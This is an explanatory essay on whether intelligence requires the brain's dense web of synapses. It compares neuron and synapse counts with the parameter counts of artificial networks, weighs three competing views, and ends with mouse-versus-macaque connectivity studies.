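# Is the brain's dense web of synapses necessary for intelligence?

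## What the claim says and what has been counted in the brain

The human brain is a network of nerve cells, or neurons, which pass signals to one another through junctions that biologists call synapses. The usual estimates put the neurons at about 86 billion and the synapses at somewhere between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion. Many people conclude from the size of the second number that nothing with far fewer connections could be intelligent, where intelligence means the ability to learn and to solve many kinds of problem. (Whether such a system would also be conscious is a different question.)

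The claim now has practical relevance because the largest artificial networks have fewer connections than a brain. *Hostages* (Mordecki, 2026), an essay on the future of mathematics, compares the 10¹¹ to 10¹² adjustable numbers in those networks with the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. By these figures, the brain has 100 to 10,000 times as many connections. But the synapse estimate is less certain than it looks, and "dense" can refer to several quantities that do not rise and fall together.

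### Neurons, synapses and parameters

A neuron has a cell body, which holds the nucleus, and two kinds of branches. Its dendrites collect signals from other cells. Its axon, a fibre that can run a long way before it splits, carries the neuron's own signal out. A synapse is a junction where the axon of one neuron meets another neuron, most often on a dendrite. When a pulse arrives there, the axon typically releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Signals cross a synapse mainly in one direction, so a connection from neuron A to neuron B is distinct from one from B to A. Synapses also differ in strength, and neuroscientists attribute much of learning to changes in strength.

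Artificial networks descend from a drastic simplification of this cell. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated the neuron as a logic device that is either on or off, a step that Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) describes as the accidental foundation of artificial intelligence. A modern artificial unit is hardly more complicated. It computes

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

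where the x's are the numbers arriving from other units, each w is the strength of one connection, b is a constant that shifts the total, and f is a simple fixed function, for instance one that replaces any negative total with zero. The w's and b are parameters: the numbers that training adjusts. Most parameters are connection strengths, which is why people set them beside synapses.

In *More than MACs*, a review of brain-inspired computing, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) makes this equation to compare energy use, treating one synaptic event as one multiplication. He calls the comparison "undoubtedly reductive", since a real synapse releases its transmitter partly at random and its timing matters. The equation is used here only to show what people are comparing.

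### The neurons

Textbooks long put the number of neurons in the human brain at 100 billion. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, looked for the origin of that figure and could not find one. In 2007, she and her colleague Roberto Lent had informally asked senior neuroscientists about it. Most believed that someone had established the number, but none could name the study. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traces the published estimates from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981. The literature then settled on 100 billion around 1991, for no reason he could identify.

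The figure that replaced it comes from *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain* (Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2009). Neurons are hard to count in place because some regions hold far more of them per cubic millimetre than others, so the team broke down the tissue and counted loose cell nuclei instead. They took the brains of four men aged 50 to 71 who had shown no cognitive impairment, separated the main regions, and ground each region in detergent until only the nuclei remained in the liquid. They shook the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, counted those in a small drop, and scaled up to the full volume to get the number of cells in the region. To find how many were neurons, they added an antibody that sticks to a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons, then checked at least 500 nuclei to see what share it had marked. Each brain took four to six weeks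 to process.

The average was 86.1 billion neurons and 84.6 billion other cells. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet on which reasoning and language heavily depend, makes up 82% of the brain's mass together with the white matter beneath it, but it held only 16.3 billion neurons, or 19%. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for helping to coordinate movement, makes up 10% of the mass but held 69 billion, or 80%. Most of these are granule cells, very small neurons with only a handful of synapses each, according to notes on synapse numbers by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Most of the neurons in the total are therefore among the brain's least connected. The total is also a poor way to rank species by intelligence. An African elephant has 257 billion neurons, 97.5% of them in the cerebellum, according to *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel,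 Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014).

How firm is the 86 billion? Goriely, a mathematician, accepts the method for the sake of argument and asks what four brains can support. With a mean of 86.1 billion, a standard deviation of 8.1 billion and four data points, the 95% confidence interval for the population mean is

86.1 ± 3.182 × 8.1/√4, or roughly 73 to 99 billion.

The multiplier 3.182 is large because the sample is small. Lent's group later used the same technique on five women aged 71 to 84 and found an average of 67.3 billion neurons, with an interval of about 61 to 73 billion. The men's and women's intervals meet only at their edges. The men's brains were heavier, which might explain some of the gap, but among the five women the number of neurons showed no clear relation to brain weight. Goriely says that no one knows how many neurons the human brain has.

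Stereology, the other main way of counting, gives different totals. Researchers examine randomly sampled thin sections under rules meant to give every cell the same chance of being counted. Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius (2014) review such work from their own laboratory and others in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*. Among 94 Danes, the neocortex, which is nearly all of the human cerebral cortex, averaged 19 billion neurons in women and 23 billion in men, with individuals ranging from 14.7 to 32 billion. The review reports 109 billion granule cells in the cerebellum, where Azevedo and colleagues found 69 billion neurons of all types. Adding the stereological figures for the two regions gives about 130 billion neurons for the brain.

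The popular figure of 100 billion neurons therefore falls between the results of two methods that disagree. Its main flaw was that nobody had measured it. Eighty-six billion is the best direct count of whole brains and the sensible figure to use when the second digit doesn't matter. It doesn't matter here because the dispute is over a factor of two at most, while the gap between the brain and artificial networks is at least a hundredfold on Mordecki's figures.

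### The synapses

Synapses are too small to count this way under an ordinary microscope. In *Stereology of neuronal connections*, Tang, Nyengaard and colleagues (2003) estimated the number in the neocortex of five young men with an average age of 21.8. They took small blocks at random from each of the four lobes, stained them to make the synapses visible, cut them into slices 50 to 90 nanometres thick, and photographed neighbouring slices with an electron microscope. They counted a synapse only if it appeared in one slice and was absent from the next. This counts each synapse once, at the edge where it ends, so large synapses are not counted more often than small ones. They then multiplied the number of synapses per unit of volume, corrected for 22% shrinkage of the tissue, by the volume of the neocortex, and got a total of 165 trillion.

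The team examined an average of 288 synapses per brain, so each one represented more than half a trillion others. A small random sample can still be good, and the team put the sampling error for one brain at about 14%. The small number of brains is a bigger concern. *Aging and the human neocortex* (Pakkenberg, Pelvig and colleagues, 2003) gives the much-quoted figure of about 150 trillion synapses. An earlier paper by Tang's group, *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001), gives 164 trillion, also from five young men. The author lists overlap and the brains are probably the same ones, so the three papers are probably not independent confirmations.

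All of these figures cover only the neocortex, and totals for the whole brain are extrapolations. AI Impacts estimates that the whole brain has 1.3 to 2.3 times as many synapses as the neocortex, based on the neocortex taking up about 80% of the brain's volume and using 44% of its energy. That gives 180 to 320 trillion synapses, which the project calls a guess. The usual range goes up to 1,000 trillion, about three times the upper end of this guess. That higher figure may be correct, but it does not follow from the cortical counts.

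### Four meanings of "dense"

Someone who calls the brain densely connected could have any of four quantities in mind.

| Measure | Definition | Human figure |
|---|---|---|
| Total synapses | All the synapses in a brain or region | 150 to 165 trillion in the neocortex |
| Inputs per neuron | Synapses that one neuron receives | About 7,000 on average in the neocortex; a handful in a cerebellar granule cell |
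| Synaptic density | Synapses in a given volume of tissue | About 280 million per cubic millimetre of neocortex |
| Connection fraction | Share of all possible pairs of neurons that actually connect | About 2 in 100 million |

Whether a bigger cortex is more densely connected depends on the measure. If a cortex doubles in size by adding more of the same tissue, and each neuron keeps the same number of inputs, total synapses double. Inputs per neuron and synaptic density stay the same. The connection fraction halves, because each neuron now connects to half as large a share of the others.

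The number of inputs per neuron is calculated by dividing synapses by neurons, so any error in the neuron count affects it. Tang and colleagues divided their 165 trillion synapses by a stereological count of neurons and got 6,940. Dividing by the 16.3 billion cortical neurons that Azevedo's team found would give about 10,000. Multiplying neurons by synapses per neuron to recover the total can also introduce an error. *On human nanoscale synaptome*, a paper on the storage needed to describe every human synapse, halves this product to avoid counting each synapse twice, once at its sender and once at its receiver. That is correct if the per-neuron figure includes outputs as well as inputs. Tang's figure counts each synapse only once, so halving the product would leave out half of the cortex's synapses.

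Of these measures, synaptic density varies most from study to study. *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex* (1979) gives 1.1 billion synapses per cubic millimetre for one layer of one frontal region in adults, four times Tang's average for the whole neocortex. Some of this gap could be a real difference between layers, but differences in method are at least as likely a cause. *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex*, an entry in the BioNumbers database of biological quantities, repeats a popular claim that the cortex has 150 trillion synapses, with "about a trillion" per cubic centimetre. The two figures cannot both be right, since together they imply a cortex of 150 cubic centimetres, and the five cortices in Tang's study averaged 590.

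Density is also misleading when the tissue changes volume. Tang and colleagues found that insulated nerve fibres filled almost the same share of the brain's white matter in younger and older women (33% and 32%). But the older women had less white matter, and their fibres had a total volume of 129 cubic centimetres, compared with 156 in the younger women.

The connection fraction takes a short calculation. Among N neurons there are N × (N − 1) ordered pairs, since A to B and B to A count separately, and for large N this is practically N². Taking the cortical count of synapses and the whole brain's neurons:

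1.5 × 10¹⁴ ÷ (8.6 × 10¹⁰)² ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁸

That is 2 in 100 million. The calculation divides the number of synapses in the cortex by the number of possible neuron pairs in the whole brain, but the fraction remains very small when this mismatch is corrected. It is about 14 in 100 million for the whole brain, assuming 10¹⁵ synapses, and about 56 in 100 million for the cortex alone, which has 16.3 billion neurons. These figures are upper limits for the synapse totals they assume, because the calculation counts each synapse as connecting a new pair of neurons, whereas two neurons often share several synapses.

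By this measure the brain is extremely sparse, and it could hardly be otherwise. Connecting every neuron to every other would take some 7 × 10²¹ synapses, which would fill about 26,000 cubic metres, or ten Olympic swimming pools, at the density Tang's group measured. The fraction is roughly the number of inputs per neuron divided by the number of neurons, so it falls as a network grows unless the inputs per neuron grow as fast. A network of 7,001 neurons in which each receives one connection from every other has a fraction of 1. A human cortex with the same 7,000 inputs per neuron has a fraction of about 4 in 10 million. A small artificial network in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer has a much higher fraction than the brain, and nobody takes that as a sign of intelligence. People who call the brain's web dense must mean the total number of synapses or the number of inputs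 per neuron.

### Two maps of a cubic millimetre

Sampling gives totals and averages, but to learn which neurons connect to which, researchers have to trace every branch through a block of tissue. Two teams have recently done this at the scale of a cubic millimetre. Shapson-Coe and colleagues (2024) mapped a piece of human cortex with about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. The MICrONS consortium (2025) mapped a piece of a mouse's visual cortex measuring 870 by 1,300 by 820 micrometres (a little over 0.9 cubic millimetres). *Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex*, a study based on the larger part of the mouse volume, describes the procedure. An electron microscope images the block slice by slice. Software then follows each cell from one slice to the next, detects the synapses and identifies the two cells that each synapse connects, and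 people correct the software's errors.

Dividing the 150 million human synapses by the 57,000 cells gives about 2,600 per cell, well under half of what Tang's group found per neuron. A reader could easily mistake the per-cell figure for the number of inputs a human neuron has.

Most of the shortfall arises because the cell count includes cells that are not neurons. Many cells in the cortex are glia, which support and insulate neurons, and others line the blood vessels. Azevedo and colleagues found 1.48 non-neuronal cells for every neuron in the grey matter of the cortex. If the mapped sample had the same mix, only about 23,000 of its cells were neurons, which gives about 6,500 synapses per neuron. This is close to Tang's 6,940, but partly by luck, because the sample has only about half as many synapses per cubic millimetre as Tang's average.

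The edges of the block cause a different sort of error. A neuron whose body lies inside may have dendrites that extend past the cut face, and the synapses on those lost lengths are missing from the map. Dendrites also enter from neurons outside, and their synapses are counted even though their cell bodies are not. In an average over the block, these losses and gains should roughly cancel if the tissue on both sides of the cut is alike, but the layers of the cortex differ, so this isn't guaranteed in a small sample. For a single neuron that has lost dendrites to the cut, the count of inputs is only a minimum. The mouse volume is big enough to contain the whole dendritic tree of a typical cortical neuron, so all the inputs to a cell near the middle can be counted, but not those to a cell near a face. The problem is worse for axons, because many run far beyond any block of this size.

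Measuring inputs per neuron therefore requires either neurons whose dendrites lie entirely within the map or, as in Tang's work, a total for the entire cortex, where no dendrites are cut off at the edge of a sample.

### Three versions of the claim

The claim that dense connection is necessary for intelligence comes in three strengths:

- The human version holds that a human brain needs its dense web of synapses to be intelligent.
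- The animal version extends this to any brain.
- The general version extends it to any intelligent system, including an artificial one.

People switch between the three versions, often within one argument, but the same evidence can affect each version differently. If the general version is true, so are the other two, so a person of normal intelligence with a small fraction of the usual synapses would be a counterexample to all three. An intelligent animal with few synapses would not refute the human version, and an intelligent machine with few connections would refute only the general version. Evidence for a narrower version does not support the broader ones in the same way. If people who lose synapses always lost abilities, that would be good evidence that human brains depend on their synapses, but little evidence that all intelligence does. Similarly, the fact that a petrol car stops when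 its tank is empty is little evidence about whether a vehicle could run on something else.

A condition is necessary for intelligence if there is no intelligence without it, and sufficient if its presence guarantees intelligence. Oxygen, for example, is necessary for a wood fire but not sufficient. The claim here is only that dense connections are necessary, so a densely connected system that is not intelligent does not count against it. A finding that more synapses go with more intelligence is only weak support, because something can increase intelligence without being necessary for it, just as fertiliser raises the yield of a field that would have produced a crop anyway. The best test is to examine cases where the dense connections are absent, or nearly so, and see whether intelligence is absent too.

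To be tested this way, the claim also needs a threshold. Any intelligent network trivially needs some connections, since units that exchange nothing cannot combine their information. The claim is worth debating only if it means that intelligence requires connectivity near the brain's level, either in total (around 10¹⁴ connections) or per neuron (thousands of inputs). Its defenders seldom specify which they mean, or how far below the human figure an intelligent system would have to be to count against the claim.

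## Three answers to whether dense connection is necessary

Scientists disagree about what the brain's synapse count implies. Some hold that intelligence requires dense connection (the necessity view). Others think intelligence depends on how much a network can learn in total and how well its learning method works, regardless of how densely a brain is connected (the capacity view). A third group puts more weight on how the connections are arranged, or on what a single neuron can do (the organisation view). Few of the people quoted here were trying to settle this question, and their arguments often need premises they left unstated.

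### The necessity view

Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) give one of the clearest recent statements of the necessity view in a single paragraph of *Physical Foundation Models*. The paper proposes building trained networks directly into glass or semiconductors, so that light or current passing through the material does the computing. They think such devices might hold 10¹⁵ or even 10¹⁸ parameters, compared with about 10¹² in the largest networks today. One reason they want so many is what they call the biology counting argument. The human brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, and its neurons behave in far more complex ways than artificial units. From this, they consider it reasonable to hypothesise that human-level intelligence may take 10¹⁵ parameters, or perhaps 10¹⁸ or 10²¹.

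That range is wide because neurons are complex. If each synapse were equivalent to exactly one parameter, 10¹⁴ parameters would be enough. The three larger figures imply 10, 10,000 and 10 million parameters per synapse, and the paper includes no calculation for choosing among them. The choice has large practical consequences. By the paper's estimate, 10¹⁸ parameters would fill about 250 square metres of today's densest flash memory and take 90 days to read once at a terabit per second.

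Wright and colleagues write that they "don't claim to know" whether future AI will need models this large. Their other reasons for building the hardware are that people tend to use whatever computing capacity exists and that the same techniques would make smaller models cheaper to run.

Unlike most versions of the claim, the counting argument provides a threshold, but it applies to the total number of parameters. A network with 10¹⁵ parameters spread over a huge number of sparsely connected units would meet it, so the argument doesn't support the idea that each neuron needs thousands of inputs.

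The argument is weak where it infers what intelligence needs from what the brain has. The brain is a single working example, which shows that 10¹⁴ synapses can be enough for intelligence but not how few would be enough.

An argument from evolution fills part of this gap. The human brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but accounts for roughly a fifth of the body's energy use at rest. Much of that energy goes to connections. Werbos and Wack (2026), in *Beyond scaling*, point out that an insulated axon has to regenerate each pulse at every gap in its insulation, which takes energy. Long connections also take up room. Across 59 species of mammal, the volume of white matter (the insulated axons beneath the cortex) grows as the volume of grey matter (where the cell bodies and most synapses are) to the power 1.23, so doubling the grey matter multiplies the white matter by about 2.3.

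If many synapses were idle, a mutation that removed them would save energy without reducing ability, and over millions of years its carriers would tend to leave more offspring. On this reasoning, the synapses that remain must be useful enough to justify the energy they use. A finding about human neurons fits this argument. In nine of ten mammal species, larger neurons in one layer of the cortex have more ion channels (pores that let charged particles through the cell's membrane) per unit of membrane. Human neurons have far fewer than this pattern predicts, so they use less energy. Werbos and Wack suggest that the energy saved may have gone into long-range connections.

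But a synapse can be worth the energy it uses without contributing to intelligence, for instance by helping an animal see or keep its balance. Natural selection also can't match a young animal's connections in advance to what it will need to learn, so a surplus may be the most efficient way to prepare it, even if the adult could solve the same problems with fewer. And the energy needs of living tissue are weak evidence about machines, so the argument supports at most the human and animal versions of the claim.

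The necessity view needs four premises:

- N1: Most of the brain's synapses do useful work.
- N2: That work is what makes people and animals intelligent, so a brain with far fewer synapses would be far less intelligent.
- N3: One synapse does at least as much as one parameter.
- N4: No other design or learning method can produce the same intelligence from far fewer connections.

The evolutionary argument supports N1 and, more weakly, N2. The general version also requires N4, and neither argument gives direct evidence for it. Defenders of the general version can reply that people are the only systems everyone agrees have human-level intelligence.

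### The capacity view

Alan Turing guessed at a far smaller requirement in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The paper introduced the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity at the time ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. Turing favoured the lower end and believed that only a very small fraction was used for the higher kinds of thinking, while most of the rest probably stored visual impressions. He wrote that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ bits to play the game satisfactorily.

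At 8 bits per parameter, Turing's 10⁹ bits is 125 million parameters. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model by current standards, has 8 billion, which is 64 times as many, and the largest networks have about 8,000 times as many. Turing did not derive his figure, and it may well be too low, but his reason for aiming low is still good. If most of the brain's capacity serves sight and movement, the synapse count of the whole brain overstates what reasoning and conversation require.

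Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, said in a 2023 television interview (reposted in part by Digital Scholarship) that the biggest chatbots have about a trillion connections and the brain has about 100 trillion. Because the chatbots still hold far more knowledge than any person, he inferred that they have "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

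The method is backpropagation, which works out how much each connection strength contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Hinton went further at an October 2023 panel, whose transcript comes from CBMM (2023), a research centre at MIT. He thinks digital systems that learn by backpropagation, and that people can copy exactly, are probably a better form of intelligence, one that "couldn't evolve because it's so energy-intensive". The energy argument then supports the opposite conclusion. If evolution had to work with limited energy, the brain shows what was possible in living tissue under that limit, and a design that evolution could not reach might need fewer connections.

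Hinton still made the comparison in a lecture in Hobart in January 2026. According to Stellar Moments' summary of the lecture, *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), GPT-5 has about 1% as many connections as a brain but thousands of times as much knowledge. OpenAI has not published the model's size, so the 1% is an estimate. The summary attributes the difference to sharing between copies of a model. Ten thousand copies can each train on a different part of the internet and then average the changes to their connection strengths, so every copy learns from all the data. Two copies can share a billion bits this way, while a spoken sentence conveys about 100.

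If copying explains why the model knows more, the comparison is weaker evidence about connections than it first seems. A model trained on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes may know more even if a parameter holds no more than a synapse does. Hinton's figures would then show that about a trillion parameters are enough to store that much knowledge. Storing knowledge is also not the same as intelligence, since an encyclopedia contains more facts than most of its readers know without being intelligent.

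At the MIT panel, Hinton also made a more relevant point about learning. He said that people used to compare how much an MIT student and an untrained network learn from a few examples, though the student has years of earlier learning to draw on. He argued that the difference is much smaller when a large language model that has already learned a great deal is compared with the student on a new task. He cited no particular experiment.

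It is less obvious why capacity should help with puzzles that need hardly any knowledge, a problem Scott Alexander discusses in Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*. In a typical IQ question, the test-taker sees a pattern of shapes and has to find the missing one. Alexander doubts that a larger brain does better by storing more old puzzles, because someone who has practised on thousands of them will still lose to a genius who has not.

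His best answer is superposition. A network has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it uses each unit for several concepts, and the concepts then interfere with one another. Some geometry shows why size helps. Treat each concept as a direction in a space with one dimension per unit. With n units, only n directions can be exactly at right angles, and so free of interference, but there is room for many more that are nearly at right angles. Two directions picked at random overlap by about 1/√n. If k other concepts are active at the same strength, the interference is about

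√(k/n)

of the signal. With 25 other concepts active, this comes to half the signal in a network of 100 units and a twentieth in a network of 10,000. Alexander speculates that solving a puzzle means searching through many possible answers before the brain's representation of the problem fades, and that less interference makes the search more accurate.

He quotes a friend who gives a more general reason. Learning means finding, among the functions a network could compute, one that fits the examples. A sum of sine waves can approximate any continuous curve, but a closer fit takes more waves. Similarly, a network that is too small cannot represent the right answer. One that is barely large enough can, but the answer overlaps with wrong ones, and improving on one problem may make the network worse at another. A network with more parts than it needs has many ways to represent the answer, so it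 finds one sooner, especially when its signals are noisy.

This gives defenders of the capacity view a good reply to the evolutionary argument. Surplus synapses may be worth maintaining because they make learning quicker or more reliable, in which case N1 could be true and N4 false. But the same reasoning implies that every task requires a network of some minimum size. Defenders of the capacity view therefore agree with Wright and colleagues that there is a threshold, but disagree with them about whether the brain's synapse count is a good guide to it.

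Alexander's essay is mainly about neurons, and it treats parameters as a related quantity. But the two can grow at different rates. If every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, doubling the units in each layer quadruples the parameters. Superposition is a reason to want more units, but it does not show that each unit needs thousands of inputs.

The premises of the capacity view are:

- C1: Intelligence depends on how much a network can learn in total, whatever its synaptic density or its inputs per neuron.
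- C2: Many of the brain's synapses either serve other tasks or make learning easier without being indispensable.
- C3: A better learning method can get the same ability from fewer connections.
- C4: With a given method and enough data, more capacity brings more ability.

### The organisation view

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, made his case in 2024 with a cat. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024), a post on a linguistics blog, quotes his calculation from an interview. A cat's brain has about 800 million neurons, and LeCun multiplied them by 2,000 synapses each:

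800 million × 2,000 = 1.6 trillion synapses.

GPT-4, one of the largest language models at the time, reportedly had 1.76 trillion parameters, split across eight models of 220 billion each. LeCun said that a cat still reasons better than the biggest language models, and that it understands the physical world and plans complex actions. He concluded that researchers were "missing something conceptually big".

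The calculation treats one synapse as equal to one parameter, as Hinton's comparison does. Mark Liberman, who wrote the post, objects that a synapse and the cells it joins are much more complicated than a parameter, though he adds that nobody is sure how much this matters. If a synapse were worth 100 parameters, GPT-4 would have been about a hundredth the size of a cat's brain, which would be enough to explain its failure to match a cat. A reader of the blog pointed out that the comparison is also biased in the opposite direction, because much of a cat's brain handles tasks that a language model does not have to do, such as coordinating its walk. Liberman also notes that "smart" covers many different abilities, including some that cats lack, such as summarising the news.

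Even if the figures were exact, LeCun's argument would show only that 1.6 trillion connections are not sufficient for a cat's intelligence. This does not contradict the view that dense connection is necessary. Someone could agree with him that today's networks have the wrong design and still believe that the right design would need 10¹⁴ connections. His argument is a stronger objection to the view that size alone will produce intelligence.

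LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion to develop a different kind of AI. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026) reports a July talk in which he said no machine can do what a ten-year-old, or even a house cat, can do. He attributes this to what a network learns from and what it learns to predict. All the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, and he estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much through vision alone, or a little under 2 megabytes a second over some 16,000 waking hours. Unlike text, the child's data show how objects move and fall.

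A language model can score every word in its vocabulary as a possible next word, but no system can list every possible next frame of a video. A network trained to predict each pixel produces a blurry average. LeCun's alternative, JEPA, turns a scene into an abstract representation and makes its predictions there. It should be able to predict that a dropped bottle will fall without predicting where every drop of water will land.

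LeCun's verdict on larger language models varies. At a conference in June, he said that building better ones could be one path, but "kind of a slow way", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). He was blunter with the BBC, saying they were no path even to the intelligence of an animal because they cannot handle data from the real world, as DCNews' *Modelele actuale de AI „nu sunt inteligente”* reported in Romanian. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes the limits of language models as "architectural, not parametric", meaning that more parameters would not remove them. The paper discusses GPT-4.5 and its contemporaries, and later models can test its prediction.

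Subutai Ahmad, of the neuroscience-inspired AI company Numenta, describes one possible better organisation in the Microsoft Research podcast *Will machines ever be intelligent?* He says the cortex has roughly 100,000 columns of perhaps 50,000 neurons each, all with essentially the same internal circuit. According to Numenta's theory, each column receives a small part of the input, such as one degree of the visual field, and builds its own model of the world. The columns then reach a shared interpretation by something like a vote. They all keep learning as they work, and a person can learn something new without disturbing existing knowledge.

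The numbers are rough, since 100,000 columns of 50,000 neurons make 5 billion neurons, less than a third of the 16.3 billion that Azevedo's team counted in the cortex. The theory is also compatible with the capacity view, because if the whole cortex repeats one circuit, a bigger cortex could be more copies of it.

Werbos and Wack reject that idea for the evolution of brains. Paul Werbos developed backpropagation in his 1974 doctoral thesis, and David Wack works on brain imaging. They sort mammals into four levels according to how their brains produce and spread the feedback signals from which neurons learn:

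- Rodents learn only from their own experience.
- Primates also have mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same, so they can learn by watching.
- Humans have the cheaper neurons described above and more long-range connections. Separate branches of a human dendrite can also respond on their own, so one neuron can do some of the work of several.
- Cetaceans (whales and dolphins) lack the layer of cortex that receives most incoming signals in land mammals, and route those signals differently.

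They write that "No lineage reached a higher level by adding more of the same". They also argue that connection is not enough, because signals have to arrive at the right time. They cite an analysis of recordings from the cortex in which neurons seemed to fire in a forward sequence and then in reverse, in cycles of about 153 milliseconds. Reversing the first half of a cycle predicted the second half with about a third less error than repeating it did. This is consistent with feedback passing backwards through the cortex, but does not show that the feedback carries a learning signal.

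Their best evidence that organisation can stand in for connections comes from comparing rodents with primates. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* (Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel, 2013) found that, for a similar number of cortical neurons, primates have less white matter than rodents and a smaller "connectivity fraction", the share of cortical neurons with long-range connections through the white matter. This is different from the share of all possible pairs of neurons that connect. By the exponents that Werbos and Wack take from that study, doubling the number of cortical neurons multiplies white matter by about 4 in rodents but only 2.1 in primates. Primate brains therefore add much less long-range wiring than rodent brains as the number of neurons increases. These figures don't measure short-range connections, which also contain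 synapses.

Using Werbos and Wack's paper as evidence about intelligence has two problems. It is a Perspective, a type of article in which scientists argue for a viewpoint, and they explicitly rank architectures rather than cognition. The highest level in their scheme belongs to whales and dolphins, although nobody has recorded a cetacean's brain activity during complex behaviour. The step to humans is also open to dispute. Azevedo's team concluded from the cell counts that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, with about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size, so the step looks much more like adding more of the same.

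The organisation view rests on these premises:

- O1: Networks with similar numbers of connections can differ greatly in intelligence.
- O2: Most of that difference comes from how the connections are arranged, what each neuron can do, or what the network learns to predict.
- O3: Adding connections to a poor design will not make up for the design.
- O4: A good enough design needs far fewer connections than a human brain has.

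LeCun, Ahmad, and Werbos and Wack argue mainly for O1 to O3, which are all compatible with the necessity view. Only O4 contradicts that view, and it is the premise they support with the least evidence.

### Where the views make different predictions

Six questions separate the views, though few of them separate all three at once.

1. Do more intelligent species have denser connections? If the animal version is true, no intelligent animal should have a small fraction of the usual connectivity. On the capacity view, an animal could have few inputs per neuron as long as its total capacity was large (C1). O1 predicts that some species will be much more intelligent than others with as many synapses.

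2. Do synapse numbers track intelligence among healthy people? N2 and C4 both lead one to expect that people with more synapses will tend to score higher, so a positive result would not decide between them. If there is no clear relation, differences in organisation become a more likely explanation for differences in scores.

3. What happens when synapses or brain tissue are missing, or when there are too many synapses? This is the most direct test of N2. If extra synapses do harm, then C4 does not hold for brains without qualification.

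4. What is one synapse worth beside one parameter? Hinton and LeCun count them one for one, while the counting argument implies anything from ten to ten million parameters per synapse. A high figure would weaken both Hinton's comparison and the cat argument. A figure below one would contradict N3.

5. How many connections does a network need for a given task? Mathematical results can set lower limits for some tasks, and engineers can delete connections from a trained network to see when it fails. If most connections turn out to be removable, the remaining issue is whether the network needed them while it was learning, as C2 allows.

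6. What happens to the abilities of language models as they grow? C4 predicts continued improvement, and O3 predicts that some important abilities will stay out of reach until the design changes. N4 would be false if a model with around 10¹² parameters matched people across many kinds of problem, unless each of its parameters did the work of many synapses.

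## Do more intelligent species have denser connections?

If intelligence requires dense connections, a species whose neurons have few synapses should not be intelligent, whatever other strengths its brain has. Mice, macaques and humans are the obvious species to compare first, because few people would dispute how to rank their intelligence. Synapse counts that can be compared across species are recent. Older studies covered a handful of species, and each laboratory used its own method, so an apparent difference between two species could have come from the difference in methods.

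### Mice and macaques

*Primate neuronal connections are sparse in cortex as compared to mouse* (Wildenberg, Rosen and colleagues, 2021) examines the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see, in adult mice and rhesus macaques. The team chose neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the cortex's six layers because their distinctive shapes are similar in both species. According to the University of Chicago's *UChicago, Argonne study finds mouse neurons have two to five times more synapses*, they measured the shapes of 107 macaque and 81 mouse neurons in electron microscope images, and identified nearly 6,000 synapses in the macaque tissue and over 9,700 in the mouse tissue.

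Macaque neurons received two to five times fewer synapses than similar mouse neurons. This held for both excitatory synapses, which make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and inhibitory ones, which make it less likely. Smaller cells don't explain the difference. An earlier version of the paper, *Primate neuronal connections are sparse as compared to mouse* (2020), reported that neurons in the two species were about equally close together, had cell bodies of similar volume and branched in similar patterns.

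Gregg Wildenberg told the university the result was surprising because people tend to assume "having more neuronal connections means that you're smarter". He added that the macaque brain still has more synapses in total, since it has more neurons.

The team then looked for a reason why a larger brain might have fewer inputs per neuron. Matt Rosen trained recurrent networks, artificial networks whose units send signals back to one another, on several cognitive tasks. Training usually reduces only a network's errors, but here it also reduced a penalty on either the signals units sent or the connections they kept. When connections were penalized, networks with more units ended up with fewer connections per unit, which is how macaques differ from mice. Penalizing signals did not have this effect. The model shows that the resources synapses use could produce the difference between the species,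 but not that they did so in evolution. It also qualifies the energy argument for the necessity view. Even if natural selection keeps only useful synapses, a larger network may spread the same work over more units and give each one fewer inputs.

The comparison is seriously limited by its choice of region. According to *The meso-connectomes of mouse, marmoset, and macaque*, a review of how the three species' brains are wired, mouse neurons have more synapses than neurons in a macaque's primary visual cortex but fewer than those in its dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region that helps hold information in mind. Mice show no such difference between the regions studied so far. If Wildenberg's team had looked at prefrontal neurons, they might well have found more synapses per neuron in the macaque than in the mouse.

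The comparison between species also depends on the animals' ages. In *Isochronic development of cortical synapses in primates and mice*, Wildenberg, Li and colleagues (2023) counted synapses on spines, the tiny knobs on dendrites where most excitatory synapses sit. In layers 2 and 3 of the visual cortex, an adult mouse had 2.1 per micrometre of dendrite and an adult macaque had 0.86. A 75-day-old macaque had 2.44, more than the adult mouse. Each figure comes from a single animal, so we can't tell from them how much individuals vary.

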